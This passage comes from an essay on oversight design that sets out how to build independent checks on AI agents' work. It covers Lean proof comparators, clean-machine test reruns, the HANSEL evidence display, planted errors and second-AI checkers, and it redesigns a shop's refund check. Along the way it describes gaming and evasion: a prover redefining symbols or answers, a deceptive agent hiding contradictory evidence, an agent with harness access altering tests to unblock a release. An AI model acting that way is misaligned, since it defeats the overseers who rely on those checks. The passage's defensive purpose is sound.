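4. It checks that the two statements match, including every definition they depend on.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then runs the proof through the kernel again.

A prover that changes the meaning of a symbol therefore fails at step 4, even if the statement looks the same. The overseer must not run the solution file beforehand, because it could contain code that alters the challenge file.

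The overseer still has to ask the right question. Suppose the challenge is to find out whether a conjecture is true, and the prover gets to define the answer. The prover could define the answer as the conjecture itself, then prove that the two are equivalent. Comparator would accept this, so Reservoir advises that another checker, possibly a person, always examine such solutions.

The strict check also has practical drawbacks. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* describes a faster tool that trusts the Lean environment and warns that a creative adversary could exploit that trust. It recommends isolated checkers for untrusted code, although they are slower. In a discussion between Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025), Rute warned that tools of this kind sometimes reject good proofs over extremely minor differences.

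Software teams can do the same by having someone other than the agent write acceptance tests before the work starts. In Reservoir's *lean-eval*, for example, the solver may edit its own submission and helper files but is told not to edit the challenge or the settings for the check. A company should enforce this with file permissions rather than rely on the agent to follow the instruction.

### Logs, clean machines and readable displays

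A harness can record every command and its output in storage that the agent can't change. Such records are easy to make, but long logs take time to read.

The harness can also copy the finished code to a clean machine and rerun the tests there, so that leftover files, altered test software and settings on the agent's machine can't affect the results. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes a program that grades students' proofs this way. The program rebuilds the relevant parts of each submission in a sandbox and replays them through the kernel, instead of relying on its first reading. This approach requires extra computing time and a machine that somebody has to maintain.

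For payments, the check depends on what the signer sees. A readable signing display decodes the transaction on the signer's hardware device and shows the action, the recipient and the amount. At Bybit, such a display might have shown that the transaction would replace the code controlling the wallet.

To do this, the device needs a description of each type of transaction, and the website requesting the signature must not be able to supply it. A wrong description would produce the same kind of fault as a Pollack-inconsistent proof checker.

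In the experiment with bank text messages, people accepted about one in five clearly altered account numbers, which gives a rough idea of how much readable displays could help. If three signers each read an independent display and missed a false transaction at that rate, all three would miss it about 1% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because signers who expect a routine transfer may all be inattentive at once.

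### HANSEL

Raw records are more useful if people can find the relevant part. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a system that turns an AI web agent's log into a few live web pages and highlights the evidence for the agent's answer. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, for instance, the user can see the city in the search box and correct it there.

HANSEL's evidence comes from software records, but an AI model, GPT-5.4, selects it. The harness logs the agent's actions and the pages it visited. GPT-5.4 then reads the log and the agent's answer, chooses the relevant pages and passages, and writes titles and descriptions for them. Ordinary software reopens each page and repeats the agent's clicks and searches.

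The researchers tested the model's page selection on 96 tasks for which they had marked the relevant pages by hand. The model found 86% of the marked pages, and 80% of the pages it chose were relevant. It sometimes treated its own reasoning as text on the page.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display of the answer and its source links. Both displays included the agent's full log. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could correct them.

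| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Average time for a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

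People were significantly faster and more confident with HANSEL, but not significantly more accurate ($p = 0.29$). They still failed to correct about a third of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps but didn't carefully check whether those steps were right.

HANSEL may also discourage fully independent checks. In the trials that ended with a correct answer, people using the ordinary display started by opening a browser and redoing the task themselves 24% of the time, while nobody using HANSEL started that way.

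A deceptive agent would be a harder test. The selecting model reads the agent's reasoning and is instructed to leave out plans the agent abandoned. An agent that found a contradictory page could describe it as a dead end, and the selecting model might then leave the page out of the evidence. Simple rules, such as always showing the final page and a few others chosen at random, could reduce this risk.

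Even without a good selection, HANSEL helps users notice when an answer has no recorded support. If an agent answers from memory without visiting a relevant page, HANSEL has no page to show.

### Reports that leave a receipt

The complaint codes in the voting experiment gave voters a receipt that the attacker couldn't forge. In a company, a separate ticket system could do the same by sending a case number to both the reviewer and the department responsible for the rule. Someone in that department, rather than the agent, would then close the case.

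Mathematicians' public collections show how many errors people can fix when they have a place to report them. Browning and colleagues report that a collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems, had accepted 511 fixes for statements that did not have the intended meaning. Somebody had to review those fixes, and a company likewise has to pay people to answer complaints, including mistaken ones.

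### Planted errors

A company that has set up all five parts still doesn't know whether reviewers use them. It can find out by planting errors in a small, random share of the work and counting how many of the errors reviewers report. Some of the planted errors should be missing checks, which people are especially likely to overlook. The harness needs a private list of the planted errors so that it can correct any the reviewers missed before the work goes live.

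Suppose the company plants 20 errors and reviewers catch 12. The observed detection rate is 60%, though with so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If reviewers also caught nine genuine errors in the same work, and genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the work contained about 15 genuine errors and reviewers missed about six.

The assumption that planted errors resemble real ones is often doubtful. People tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, while an agent may misread a rule in a way that nobody anticipated. A deceptive agent would also choose errors that reviewers are likely to miss. Planted errors are therefore a better test of whether people are checking at all than of how many errors remain. They also take up reviewers' time, and reviewers may resent them if managers use the results to punish individuals.

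### A second AI as checker

A second AI system can check far more work than a person can, and sometimes does it better, as Anthropic's classifier did when it blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. In audits by Browning and colleagues, AI models also found mistakes that expert reviewers had missed. The researchers gave models from two companies the original paper to compare with the formal statement, and people then reviewed the models' findings.

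AI systems have done worse at judging their own work. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI-assisted project in which three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept failing to finish the proofs and proposed bigger and bigger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before an AI system tries to prove it.

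A different model may still share the first one's errors. Suppose an agent misreads 5% of a company's rules and a second model misses 10% of those errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, errors in 0.5% of the rules go uncaught. But if half of the misreadings come from wording that misleads both models, the figure is 2.75%. Adding a third model with the same weakness would only reduce it to about 2.5%. Giving the second model a better source, such as examples from the finance department, would probably help more.

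A second AI also creates a regress, because somebody has to check its report. The regress can end when the checker finds an error and gives evidence that anyone can test. If it reports that a coat returned 28 days after delivery gets no refund, the reviewer can run that case and compare the result with the policy, without trusting the checker. A report of no errors can't be tested this way. Companies should therefore ask an AI checker for specific failures and treat its approval as much weaker evidence.

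### The refund check, redesigned

Before the shop gives the agent the refund task, someone in finance writes down a few cases, including the last day a refund is due and the first day it isn't. An £80 coat bought on March 1 and delivered on March 8 should get a full refund if the customer returns it on April 7, and nothing on April 8. The agent's function would give zero for both because it counts from purchase, and April 7 is 37 days after that. Testing the last eligible day exposes this error whenever delivery takes at least a day.

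The shop can show the agent some of the cases, which might correct its misunderstanding before it writes any code, and hide others so it can't write code just to fit them.

| Part of the check | Original version | Redesigned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The agent's summary | A release page that always requires a result from finance's cases |
| Procedure | A command from the agent | Steps the shop wrote in advance, which the agent can't edit |
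| Reference | Refunds the agent expected | Refunds the finance department expected |
| Observation | The agent's tests on the reviewer's computer | Finance's cases, run by the harness on a clean machine |
| Report | A reply in the agent's chat | A ticket that sends a case number to the reviewer and finance |

When the agent finishes, the harness runs finance's test cases. The release page shows that the April 7 return should have been refunded £80 but was refunded nothing, so the harness blocks the release. The reviewer opens a ticket, and finance confirms the rule. The agent can then correct the function, but it can't change the expected refund or close the ticket.

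The finance department's cases expose the error. The clean machine alone would not have exposed it, because the agent's twelve tests would have passed there too. The other changes make it harder for the agent to hide the result or explain it away.

### Cost, skill and the trust that remains

Independent references take a long time to write, and this is more noticeable when AI speeds up the work they are used to check. Browning's team needed ten months to write its 50 statements. Within seven weeks of publication, other teams, many using AI provers, had submitted accepted computer-checked proofs for 40 of them.

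However, a reference can be worth the effort if people reuse it. Wang and colleagues note that tests are valuable when they record requirements once and save people from repeated checking. If the finance department spends an hour writing its cases and the shop changes the refund function 20 times, that works out to three minutes per change. The hour might not be worthwhile for a script that nobody will use again.

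Overseers may also lack the skill to write a reference. Browning's team sorted 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean, and wrote no statements for the 74 in the two hardest groups. Mathlib still lacks many of the definitions such statements need. But the shop's reviewer does not need to write code or formal logic, because someone in finance can say what a customer should receive. If nobody available knows the right answer, people can still check whether the work is consistent or ask an outside expert, but they cannot fully verify it.

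People always have to trust some component. Pollack recommended a proof checker simple enough for a person to read and understand, along with independent checkers on different computers. Lean's comparator can use several kernels written by different people, so a proof that exploits a bug in one is unlikely to pass them all. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) applies a related idea to compilers, the programs that turn source code into software. It uses a second, trusted compiler to help detect hidden code in a suspect one.

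These designs still require some trust. The Lean manual says that even its strictest check assumes that the logic is sound, the sandbox is secure and the trusted statement contains no human error. But people can examine these specific assumptions, and the prover does not control the statement file.

The shop would have to trust its policy, the finance department and the harness. It should be particularly careful about who can change the harness, since an agent with that permission could rewrite the instructions, alter the test results and unblock the release.
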